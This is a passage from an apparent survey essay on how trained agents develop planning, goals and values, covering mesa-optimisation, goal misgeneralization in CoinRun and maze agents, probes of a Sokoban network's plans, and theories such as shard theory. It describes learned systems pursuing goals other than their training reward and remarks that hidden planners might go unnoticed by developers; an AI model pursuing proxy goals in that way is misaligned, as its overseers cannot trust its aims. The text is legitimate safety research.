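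Going back to earlier goals also requires that the agent had some and can recover them correctly. The woman may be mistaken about why she valued God. De Blanc's agent has no earlier goals, because its programmer wrote its utility function by hand. Only the programmer knows the reasons for its goal, so if the concepts in that goal turn out to refer to nothing, the agent would have to ask the programmer or guess.

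## How planning develops from heuristics

The theorems about world-models don't explain how an agent that starts with fixed reactions could come to plan. Gradient descent and evolution change an agent a little at a time and keep the changes that help immediately, so a complete planner is unlikely to appear all at once. Ruthenis's *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* (June 2022) describes a series of small steps that could lead to a planner. He warns that nobody has observed this process and that his account is bound to be wrong in its details. But for most of the steps, he identifies the pressure behind the step and the new part of the agent it produces, so we can compare his account with experiments.

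### From reactions to plans

Ruthenis's game-player starts as a set of heuristics. It jumps when a projectile comes near and moves right when the exit is to the right. These rules are enough as long as every level works the same way.

Suppose that levels vary in a known way, as in the earlier example of the agent that tests its jump at the start of each level. The agent now also needs a memory to keep the test result through the level. It still needs no goal, because training has already settled how it should adjust its rules to each jump height.

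Next, suppose that features of the game combine. On some levels a movement button also fires a shot, so jumping and shooting become a single action. The levels contain vases that the agent shouldn't break, enemies it should kill, and spiked ceilings that can kill it. When jumping fires a shot, the agent must not jump near a vase, and it should attack an enemy only if there are no spikes overhead. Training could store an adjustment for this one combination, but 20 features that can each be present or absent have over a million combinations, too many to prepare for separately. The agent, which doesn't plan at this stage, has to find new rules during the level by trying things and keeping what works. To tell what works, it needs its own standard of success, and Ruthenis thinks a goal first appears here. It could be any goal whose pursuit went along with high reward in training.

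Experiments can break vases or kill the agent, so the agent benefits from working out the new rules beforehand. To do this, it needs a simple world-model that represents spikes, vases and the effects of a shot. It can then rehearse in an imagined level and adjust its heuristics. The imagined level is a typical one, not the one the agent is in.

Objects may also combine, as with poisoned spikes or a boss who wears them. A model of a typical level can't cover every combination, and storing each one would take too much memory. Ruthenis thinks the agent would develop a set of basic concepts that it can add to or remove from its model. It would also develop a way to turn a combination into a single new concept that keeps only the properties that matter from the outside. He expects the goal to be one of the basic concepts, so at this stage a change of world-model can leave the goal referring to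 nothing.

If small differences between situations matter enough, the agent will do better with a model of its actual surroundings. It can then act as a planner, which proposes a sequence of actions, runs it in the model, compares the result with its goal, and tries another sequence if the result is poor.

The planner and the older heuristics will often recommend different actions. Ruthenis supposes that the heuristics have more influence at first, and that training then shifts influence towards whichever is more useful. The planner also leads the agent into unfamiliar situations, where planning works better than fixed rules, so its influence grows further. Eventually the planner controls most of the system and can rewrite the heuristics.

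The most important step in this account is the move from stored adjustments to an internal goal. Ruthenis argues more generally that a system that can do well in any unfamiliar environment must have some way to judge how it is doing. This seems right for a system that learns by trial and error, but such a system needn't have only one standard. The game agent could check for broken vases in one part of its network and for progress through the level in another. Ruthenis allows for this when he says that several small optimisers might develop in different places and compete.

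He also says that a planner is just a collection of heuristics for building models, restating goals and training other heuristics. This makes it easier to believe that planning develops gradually. It also makes it hard to say when an agent has acquired a planner.

### When training should produce search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce an optimiser, which they define as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching. If training produces a network that is an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser.

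Their main argument is that search can happen either during training or during use. Gradient descent can search for good heuristics and store them in the network, or the network can search for a good action when it meets a particular situation. They measure search in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates that remain. Suppose that there are N kinds of situation, that each requires completely different behaviour, and that training can apply P bits in total. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of them. Training has to divide the rest among the N kinds of situation, so the amount of search behind the agent's behaviour in each one is

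(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 100 and f(x) is x². If there are only two kinds of situation, the best value of x is 1, and each situation gets 50.5 bits. Heuristics alone would give it 50, so search hardly helps. If there are 20 kinds, the best value of x is 10, and each situation gets 10 bits instead of 5. A network therefore gains more from doing its own search when its environment is more varied.

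Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say that many of its assumptions are questionable. The assumption that each situation needs completely different behaviour seems the most doubtful. One rule for jumping over pits works at nearly every pit, so an environment that looks very varied may still need only a few rules.

They also give a reason for search that doesn't depend on variety. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general program for solving mazes, so training that strongly favours short programs might produce a maze-solver even with only one maze.

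Several other conditions affect whether a network learns to search. A game as simple as noughts and crosses doesn't need search, because a few rules are enough for perfect play. Memory makes search easier, since the network can store intermediate results. Pressure to respond quickly favours heuristics. Tasks that involve predicting people may favour search, because a network that models human planning could use the same machinery to plan. Finally, gradient descent must be able to reach a network that searches through small improvements, which may be difficult if most of a search algorithm has to be in place before any of it helps.

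Ruthenis's sequence may answer this last difficulty, because each of his stages is useful before the next one exists. In both accounts, variety and memory favour a planner. The CoinRun network is a poor candidate for planning on both counts, since it has no memory and a few rules get it through most levels.

### Why the planner need not aim at the reward

In *Value Formation* (November 2022), Ruthenis argues that if training does produce a planner, it usually won't aim the planner at the reward, even though this would earn the most reward. His planner takes a world-model and a target, which is a desired value for some feature of the model, and returns actions. Something else in the agent has to supply the target.

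The world-model may have no concept of the reward, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes. Even if it did, Ruthenis thinks the planner would probably not aim at the reward. The agent's heuristics contain know-how that its world-model lacks. For example, the game agent may jump at the right distance from a pit without representing that distance anywhere. If the planner bypassed the heuristics and pursued the reward directly, the agent would lose this know-how and do worse. Building a representation of the reward as a target might also take many small changes. The planner would contribute nothing until they were all in place, so a process that keeps only immediate improvements would not keep the early ones.

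Connecting the planner to the heuristics would be easier. The heuristics already conflict with one another, so Ruthenis supposes the agent has a shared channel that records how strongly each one is active. With small changes, the same signals could give the planner its targets, and even a crude connection would help at once. He thinks people show signs of this arrangement. Pain makes us look for a way to stop it, fear keeps us from considering certain plans, and a sudden threat makes us step back regardless of our plans.

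Training would then favour a planner that could work out what the heuristics do. It could imagine various situations and note which heuristics respond and what would happen if the agent obeyed them. Ruthenis expects that it could summarise each heuristic as a contextual goal, and that this goal would usually be closer to the behaviour than the reward is. A heuristic for chess serves the goal of winning at chess, whatever the agent gains by winning. Since the heuristics earned a good deal of reward before the planner existed, their contextual goals taken together are a reasonable guide to it. (Whether these goals later merge is a separate question.)

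In the coin game, the heuristics might be to keep running right and to avoid enemies. A planner that took its targets from these heuristics would look for ways to get further right without touching an enemy, and might ignore the coin.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, also argued in 2022 that reward shapes a system without becoming its aim. His argument starts from how reward enters the training process. In the simplest version of the method used on CoinRun, training changes the network's connections θ after an action a by

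Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here η is a small constant, and A is how much better things went than expected. The last term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The reward therefore determines only how far training moves the connections and whether it strengthens or weakens the action. If the character runs right and reaches the coin, training strengthens whatever produced the running, whether this had to do with coins, walls or directions. The reward itself could become the goal only if the network already had some tendency to aim at reward, and this tendency produced the actions that training strengthens. Turner thinks this could happen but that we shouldn't assume it.

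I find these arguments convincing for agents that acquire heuristics before an understanding of the world, as animals do, but weaker in other cases. Engineers can design a planner to pursue predicted reward, as they did in MuZero, a game-playing program with built-in search. And if a network had already learned how its developers were training it, it might form a concept of the reward early. Pursuing the reward would then succeed on every training level, including those where simpler goals failed. Ruthenis himself expects further training to move the planner's target closer to the reward.

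### What the coin agent learned

The CoinRun experiment tests the first part of this argument, that training on a reward can produce something other than pursuit of that reward. Langosco and colleagues trained their network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The coin often lies on the way to the end, so an agent that ignores it will still pick it up fairly often. To allow for this, they worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The trained network missed the visible coin only somewhat less often.

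*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training with the same numbers of levels and steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may be unrelated to the coin, because the trained agent had also learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the network had learned instead. They trained two connected networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. If any part of the system represented the reward, we would expect it to be the critic. But across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its prediction.

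They then let the character pass through the wall at the end. The critic had come to value the wall, and its prediction was highest just before it, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. But the actor had learned to go right, and the character went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The network didn't stop at the end of the level, so it is less likely to represent that place as a destination. A rule such as "keep going right" would explain the result, and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a system may not learn to pursue its reward, but it can't show where a planner would get its goal.

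Another of their games is closer to what Ruthenis describes. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, although they were only a means to the reward.

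More varied training can correct such mistakes. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network became much better at going for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. The mistake was harder to correct in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, and it learned to go to the corner instead. When they spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

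*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers an explanation for why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, and the agent always misses it there. The agent loses an average of only 0.01 points per level, so its policy is nearly optimal. The paper proves that training for a high average reward can leave a wrong goal in place if the levels that would expose it are rare enough. It proposes training the agent to minimise its worst regret on any level instead. An agent that misses the coin then has a regret of 10 points, however rare those levels are. The paper proves that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst regret will not have the wrong goal, but the training process must still be able to produce levels that expose the mistake.

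The *CoinRun* paper reports that an agent did generalise to the coin when it continued learning on levels with moved coins, without any information about the reward there.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, provides better evidence of learned planning. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. Most of the research concerns the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no built-in search or model of the game. Unlike the CoinRun network, it has a memory, and its usual version repeats its calculations three times before each move. It solves more levels when made to wait before its first move, which suggests it uses the time to plan. Heuristics might also explain this improvement, so researchers looked inside the network.

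The DRC's internal activity has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the agent's later behaviour from these numbers. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

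When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Sometimes it started on a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to wait for five moves, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the network was improving its plan.

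A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They prepared 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then altered the network's activity to represent "never" on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on which layer they altered, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. With random changes of about the same size, it walked the long route in 28% to 34% of cases and pushed the box along it in 4% to 32%.

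In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar plans on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they altered the plan for a box, the agent followed the change 49% of the time. The rate rose to 82% when they excluded pushes that would obviously trap the box and counted a success if the agent accepted at least one of the three alternative directions. When they stopped interfering with a plan they had made worse, the agent usually found a better one.

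The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. It apparently learned to do this to gain time to plan. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and the plan improves faster during them than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

Taufeeque and colleagues were less sure that the network searches, by which they meant forming several plans, evaluating them and picking the best. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that the network does no explicit search.

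Later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan directly from parts of the network they call path channels. Strong activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The connections between neighbouring squares extend a route one step at a time, so they contain part of a model of what a push does. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a blocked route and erases it so that another can form. If two routes compete at the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

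To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves. The agent's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other channels' stored information. The network has 59 path channels and 37 others, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced success by 41.3%. They also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which enabled an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

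Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and that its internal measure of value differs slightly from its reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in training, so a longer route should have a lower value. But activity in the path channels doesn't weaken with the length of the route. The network favours short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and so outcompete longer ones. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

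I think Taufeeque and colleagues have shown that the DRC network plans, but it is less clear whether the network contains a goal in the sense used here. In Ruthenis's account, the planner can be given any goal. In the DRC, targets start routes and obstacles suppress them, so the goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the machinery that makes the plans. The network presumably couldn't plan to push boxes into corners unless training changed its connections. Taufeeque and colleagues also couldn't work out what 21 of the 96 channels do.

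### Variety and planning

The coin agent learned from 100,000 different levels, and there is no evidence that it plans. The levels differed in layout, but the same few reactions worked on nearly all of them. Sokoban levels also differ mainly in layout, yet a push that is right in one level can ruin another that looks much the same. The important factor seems to be whether the right action depends on details that no short list of rules can cover. Ruthenis and Hubinger and colleagues both say something like this, which "varied environments produce planners" oversimplifies.

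The network also matters. The DRC has memory and time to calculate, while the CoinRun network has little of either. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a DRC that played a small version of Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban network of a different design. But they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, and that we need to better understand how the network's design and the environment contribute. The CoinRun and Sokoban agents differ in both network and environment, so we can't tell which matters more by comparing them.

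The Sokoban results also suggest that planning doesn't require all of Ruthenis's stages. The rules of Sokoban never change, so the agent doesn't need to discover them by experiment or invent new concepts. It still learned to plan, and most of the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. A planner that can handle unfamiliar rules may need Ruthenis's full sequence, but nobody has yet observed a network going through it.

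### Does the planner take over?

The path-channel experiment shows that planning controls much of the DRC's behavior, but there is less evidence that its share of control keeps growing during training. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much the network gained from eight steps of waiting at different points in training. The gain grew until about 200 million steps into training, then stayed level on hard puzzles and slowly shrank on medium-difficulty ones. They speculate that the network had developed better heuristics for deciding when to think.

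This is weak evidence against a takeover, because an agent that plans faster also gains less from waiting. Sokoban also can't provide the feedback that Ruthenis describes. In his account, the planner becomes more useful because it leads the agent into new kinds of situations, but the Sokoban agent gets the same kind of puzzle whatever it does. For a fair test, the agent's plans would have to affect which situations it meets later.

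Agents may also shift from planning back to heuristics, because a heuristic that gives the same answer is quicker. In rats, long practice can turn goal-directed actions into habits. Ruthenis's planner also trains new heuristics, so even if it took control of the agent, most of the agent's actions might still come from heuristics. The planner would be in control in the sense that it could detect when a heuristic was failing and replace it. I find this weaker claim more plausible than the claim that the agent plans everything it does.

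### Planning as a social skill

Ruthenis uses humans as an example of planning taking over from heuristics, since people have created cities and technologies that their instincts are poorly suited to. But people may have no general ability to plan far ahead. What we call long-term planning may be a collection of separate habits that we pick up from other people. Somebody may save for a pension because her colleagues do, or because she likes to think of herself as sensible, without ever having imagined being old and worked backwards from there. It is also hard to see how she could have learned to save from the results, which come decades later. Cultures may have kept the habits that happened to serve people's long-term interests, and so made people look more like planners than they are.

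This probably explains a good deal about which plans people make, but it explains less well how they adjust them. If a train is cancelled, a traveller can put together a route that she has never taken or heard anyone describe. Some goal-directed behaviour also doesn't depend on culture. The rats pressed a lever less once its food had made them ill, which meant combining two things they had learned separately, and nobody had shown them how. The Sokoban network learned to plan dozens of moves ahead with no one to imitate.

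Both views may be partly right. A basic ability to predict the results of a few actions and choose between them could develop without teaching, while people learn from each other how to apply it to careers and pensions. The evidence for the social view is mostly introspective, and people's reports of why they did something are not very reliable.

The disagreement matters for AI safety because the social view makes hidden planners seem less likely. If systems can learn sophisticated planning only piece by piece, from examples that people can also read, developers might notice them learning it. The DRC is a small counterexample, because its training contained no examples of plans and about five years passed between its introduction and the first studies that located its plans.

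## What values are and how they differ from goals

A value can outlast the goals it leads to and explain which goals replace them. A woman might cook dinner for her friends because she values their company. If the oven breaks halfway through, she will suggest a restaurant. If she finishes the dinner, she will no longer have the goal of cooking it, but she will still value her friends' company and will soon think of something else to do with them.

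This contrast has exceptions. Some goals, such as keeping the body at 37°C, are never finished, and people sometimes lose their values. Goals also generate other goals, since cooking dinner means going shopping. Goals and values differ more reliably in what happens when a plan falls through. If the woman cancels the dinner, she no longer has a reason to go shopping, but she still wants to see her friends.

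"Values" can also mean ethical principles. In *Position Paper*, Minai (2025) wants AI systems to acquire values, meaning a personal code of ethics that they apply to all their goals and actions. Alignment researchers often use the word more broadly for any lasting want a person has, whether or not it is admirable.

Neither usage specifies which part of an agent a value is, where it comes from, or how people could be mistaken about their own values. Five proposals try to answer these questions, and an example helps to compare them. Martin has enjoyed expensive cars all his adult life and would have said that he loved them. Then he spends a year in a country where nobody recognises the make of his car. He drives it on better roads than those at home and feels almost nothing, until a visiting colleague admires it and the pleasure comes back. He concludes that the pleasure always came from status.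 The proposals differ on what he valued and what he will do next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains that philosophers call a thing's value intrinsic if it has that value for its own sake, and extrinsic otherwise. The proposals disagree about whether, before Martin found out, there was already a fact about which he valued for its own sake, cars or status. It is natural to assume there was, and to say that he valued cars extrinsically, as a means to status, and wrongly believed that he valued them for themselves.

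### Terms in a utility function

The oldest proposal is that an agent's values are the terms of its utility function. The agent also needs a world-model and a planner.

Suppose Martin's function gives 10 points for being admired and none for the car itself. At home, the car brings admiration with probability 0.8, so taking it out is worth 8. Abroad, the probability is 0.1 and the car is worth 1. A watch that impresses people there with probability 0.7 is worth 7, so he should sell the car and buy the watch. If the function instead gives 8 points for driving the car and none for admiration, the car is worth 8 in both countries and he should keep it, even if he no longer enjoys driving it, because the function doesn't include pleasure. Both functions give the car the same score at home, so his behaviour there can't show which one is his, just as an agent's behaviour in CoinRun's training levels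 can't show whether it is pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

The proposal doesn't specify where the terms come from. A programmer can write them, and for a person the theory takes the preferences as given. Whether Martin can be wrong about his values depends on how literally we take the function. If it just summarises his preferences, he can be wrong only by misdescribing them or mispredicting his choices. If his brain stores the function, the part of him that talks about his values might misreport the function.

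The page *Values* calls a utility function the canonical way to represent values, but also an idealisation, because most things we would consider agents won't contain one. The idealisation can still be useful because it separates what an agent wants from what it believes, though this separation may be too clean. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), Aronowitz argues that it is incomplete to identify values with either the expected value of actions or the intrinsic reward of outcomes. She also looks for values in how humans and other animals represent the possibilities themselves. For example, someone might sort cars into dozens of kinds but treat all buses as the same. Their list of options would then already reflect some of what they care about, before they had scored any of them.

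A utility function also can't represent the history that made Martin's discovery interesting. Besides learning a new fact about cars, he learned something about how he came to want them.

### Influences that reward has strengthened

In shard theory, published in 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner propose that human values are shards, which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Shards form through reinforcement. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, which activates the brain's reward circuitry. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a lasting tendency to favour plans that involve friends.

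Pope and Turner argue that people must learn most of their values, because evolution could supply simple rewards and a way of learning but not the values themselves. A person's concept of death, for example, develops during childhood, in a place in the brain that probably differs from one person to the next. The genome can't contain instructions for finding that concept and attaching fear to it, for much the same reason that a programmer can't easily find the concept of a tree in a trained network.

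In Martin's case, admiration was the reward, and it strengthened whatever he had been thinking beforehand. Some of those thoughts were about being seen, and others were about engines or which car to buy. By now he may value cars as well as status, even though only status ever produced the reward. Learning this doesn't undo the reinforcement, so he will probably keep stopping at showroom windows for a while. The car shard should weaken only slowly, as he takes drives that nobody admires, unless his other values lead him to work against it. Martin can be wrong about his values, as people can be about their habits. For instance, he might believe that he wants to drive everywhere, when he is only drawn to driving if somebody is likely to be watching.

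A shard needs to be more than a habit if it is to count as a value. A rat that presses a lever out of habit also has a reinforced influence on its decisions. Pope and Turner's answer is that a shard can act through the world-model. A child's juice shard doesn't just trigger reaching for a cup. It favours any plan that the child expects to lead to juice, including new ones. (What happens when several shards favour different plans is a separate question.)

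One objection to the argument about the genome is that political attitudes are partly heritable, although nobody thinks the brain contains a ready-made concept of a political party. Turner replied that mathematical ability seems to be heritable too, and that evolution is unlikely to have built in mathematics. Genes could affect both by changing how the brain learns. This is a good reply, but it means the argument rules out less than it first appears to, because genes that bias learning strongly enough might determine much about a person's values without specifying any of them.

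ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared the theory with research on human learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning fairly well, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local than the theory suggests. Others have objected that people get many of their values from their culture, largely through language. Martin might read about carbon emissions and give up driving, even though no earlier reward prepared him to do so. A defender of shard theory could say that the article works by activating shards he already has, such as concern for his children, but this kind of explanation could account for almost anything if there are enough shards to choose from.

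The theory is also imprecise. Nobody has defined how large a shard is, or how to tell one shard from two. Its defenders think the best way to refute it is to disprove its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't learn by reinforcement or that evolution built in most of our motives. They admit that experiments on people are difficult, because a person's shards should depend on a history of rewards that nobody has recorded. Researchers do have that history for a trained network.

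### Several aims in a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the cheese-seeking networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network went to it in some mazes, but in others it ignored the cheese and usually headed for the top right.

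The researchers first asked whether they could predict if the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes that contained a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The closer the cheese was on each measure, the more likely the network was to go for it.

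The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters most for shard theory. An agent that only wanted its reward soon would care about the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance through walls. Before the project, Turner had predicted that straight-line distance would matter even after accounting for steps, because a shard should respond to situations that resemble those in which it formed. A follow-up analysis by the team found only weak evidence for this effect and strong evidence for the other two. Mini and colleagues later reported that the effect was mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks with different training regions. But a network whose goal was to reach the cheese soon might also show this effect if it was bad at counting steps through a maze and used straight-line distance as a rough guide.

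The researchers then inspected the 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Eleven of them had high activity where the cheese was. To test what these 11 channels did, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The 11 channels therefore affect the network mainly, though not only, by carrying information about the cheese's position.

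The researchers could also steer the network by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers, in channel 55, to +5.5 at a point that corresponded to another part of the maze. The network often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the network at each square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps along the way. In 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. The network was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top right.

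Another intervention used a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity at the start of a maze with the cheese and without it. When the researchers subtracted this vector throughout the maze, the network mostly ignored the cheese. Random changes of a similar size made its behaviour incoherent. Turner also constructed a "top-right vector" that drew the network towards the corner, and found that the two vectors could be combined. But adding the cheese vector didn't make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it avoid the corner.

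These experiments may not have changed what the network wanted. A person who loves cheese but is misled about where it is will walk to the wrong place and still love cheese. Channel 55 might likewise hold the network's information about where the cheese is, and subtracting the cheese vector might hide the cheese from it. A longer account from March 2023, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, discusses this possibility. It would explain why a cheese vector works in other mazes only if their cheese is in nearly the same place, and why adding the vector does nothing, since the network can already see the cheese. However, the network sometimes behaved differently with the vector subtracted than with no cheese in the maze, which is evidence against this explanation.

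The network is closer to having a goal than the CoinRun agent seems to be. When the researchers changed one number in it, the rest of the network computed a route to the new place. So the network represents a place to go and combines this with information about walls. A rule such as "keep going right" would not do this.

The support for shard theory is more limited. Training with a single reward produced at least two aims whose influence depends on context, as the theory would predict. But the team had expected only a cheese shard and a corner shard, and at first treated other behaviour as exceptions before deciding that the network's goals were richer than that. In some mazes it goes to neither place. The team had also picked this network because it looked interesting. The network has no memory and learned nothing after training, whereas shard theory is about people, who can reflect on their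 values and plan around them. One critic expected newer algorithms that learn a world-model, such as DreamerV3, to behave more like pure reward-maximisers, even with less varied training. This would be fairly easy to check, since the code for both DreamerV3 and the maze is public.

### Estimates, with reward as evidence

Shards vary in strength, but they aren't true or false the way beliefs are. Yet people often talk as if they had beliefs about their values, as when they say they thought they wanted something, then tried it and didn't care for it. John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks literally. In 2024 they proposed that the brain keeps a model of its own values and updates it as it updates its other beliefs, using reward signals as evidence.

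In one example of the theory, a man tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. When somebody tells him that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate. He then hears that they are very healthy and raises it again, this time without any reward, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he realizes that insects disgust people automatically, so his disgust is weak evidence about what he values, and he discounts it. This discounting, which statisticians call explaining away, is the theory's most distinctive prediction, because simple reinforcement would just add up the pleasant and unpleasant experiences.

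If these are beliefs, they should be about something. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell compare values to an object in a computer-generated video. The object exists only in the video, but a viewer can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there when the object turns round again. It counts as a thing because the shortest description of the pictures includes a single object. Similarly, a person's values are whatever consistent set of valuations gives the shortest description of the person's rewards. They accept that this is an empirical claim. If no such set described the rewards well, a sceptic who denied that the person had values would be right.

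The theory gives the clearest account of Martin's mistake. Suppose he starts out 90% sure that he values cars and thinks there is a 10% chance that he values status instead. At home somebody always saw the car, so both hypotheses predicted pleasure and years of driving taught him nothing about which was true. Abroad, nobody sees him drive. If he values cars, an unseen drive should give him no pleasure only 20% of the time, but if he values status, this should happen 80% of the time. After three drives without pleasure, the odds that he values cars have fallen from 9:1 to 9:64, a probability of about 12%, and his beliefs about his values are more accurate than before. He should expect less from cars and look for better ways to gain status, unless he decides that his pleasure in admiration is like the disgust at insects and explains that away too.

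Wentworth and Lorell distinguish this from a change in the values themselves. Ageing and having children alter a person's rewards for years, and the shortest description of those rewards may then be one set of values followed by another. Martin's case is different because he would have been just as bored driving with nobody watching ten years earlier.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent's values have changed. A rat dislikes very salty food but seeks it out when short of salt. One commenter thought it more illuminating to say that the rat always values a stable internal balance than to say that it changes its mind about salt. The reply was that the right account is whichever describes the rewards more briefly. This criterion is clear, but it would be difficult to apply to a real brain.

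Another commenter imagined a person who loses all reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. Such a person would surely use existing values to choose the rewards, so the rewards can't determine the values. The authors compared this to restoring a lost database from a temporary copy. The database is normally the authority, even if someone has to rely on the copy in an unusual case. This reply doesn't seem to go far enough. If stored estimates can guide a person, and the person can choose future rewards to fit them, the estimates play part of the role that the theory assigns to reward. People already do a little of this when they set out to acquire a taste for exercise.

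The theory also has to explain how people distinguish reliable rewards from unreliable ones. Wentworth and Lorell say that a person who feels a drug rush will conclude that something has interfered with the reward signal, just as a viewer whose screen goes half blue will blame the television. Some people instead conclude that they love the drug.

### Evaluations of thoughts

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety, made the point about drugs. He agrees that people learn about the world and form opinions about what is good in it, but he doubts that there is a hidden fact about their values that would make those opinions correct.

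In his account, the brain learns a world-model by predicting what it will sense and correcting its errors. It also learns to evaluate the thoughts this model produces, using reward supplied by innate circuits. If a child drops a ball on her foot to see what will happen, and it hurts, the idea of doing it again will seem bad. Thoughts that seem good tend to lead to planning and action, unlike those that seem bad.

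Most of these evaluations are about the world. A person thinks "capitalism is bad", not "I assess capitalism as bad". But the world-model also contains a model of the person, so he can evaluate the thought of himself pursuing something separately from the thing itself. Byrnes thinks talk of values comes from this. When an idea and the thought of oneself pursuing it both seem good, we call the idea something we want, or one of our values. When the idea seems good but the thought of pursuing it seems bad, we call it an urge. Two people can get the same rush from a drug but evaluate the thought of themselves taking it differently, so one says he loves it and the other says it has hijacked his brain.

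Martin always liked to think of himself as a man who drives fine cars. After his discovery, he sees himself as driving a car to impress people. If he is comfortable with this, he will say that he enjoys being admired and keep the car. If it embarrasses him, he will call it vanity and may sell the car. His embarrassment probably depends on the opinions of people he looks up to, so a wish for approval could make him disown his wish for status. He can be wrong about what caused his pleasure, or about how he would feel in a new situation. But whether status is one of his values or just a weakness depends on how he now regards it.

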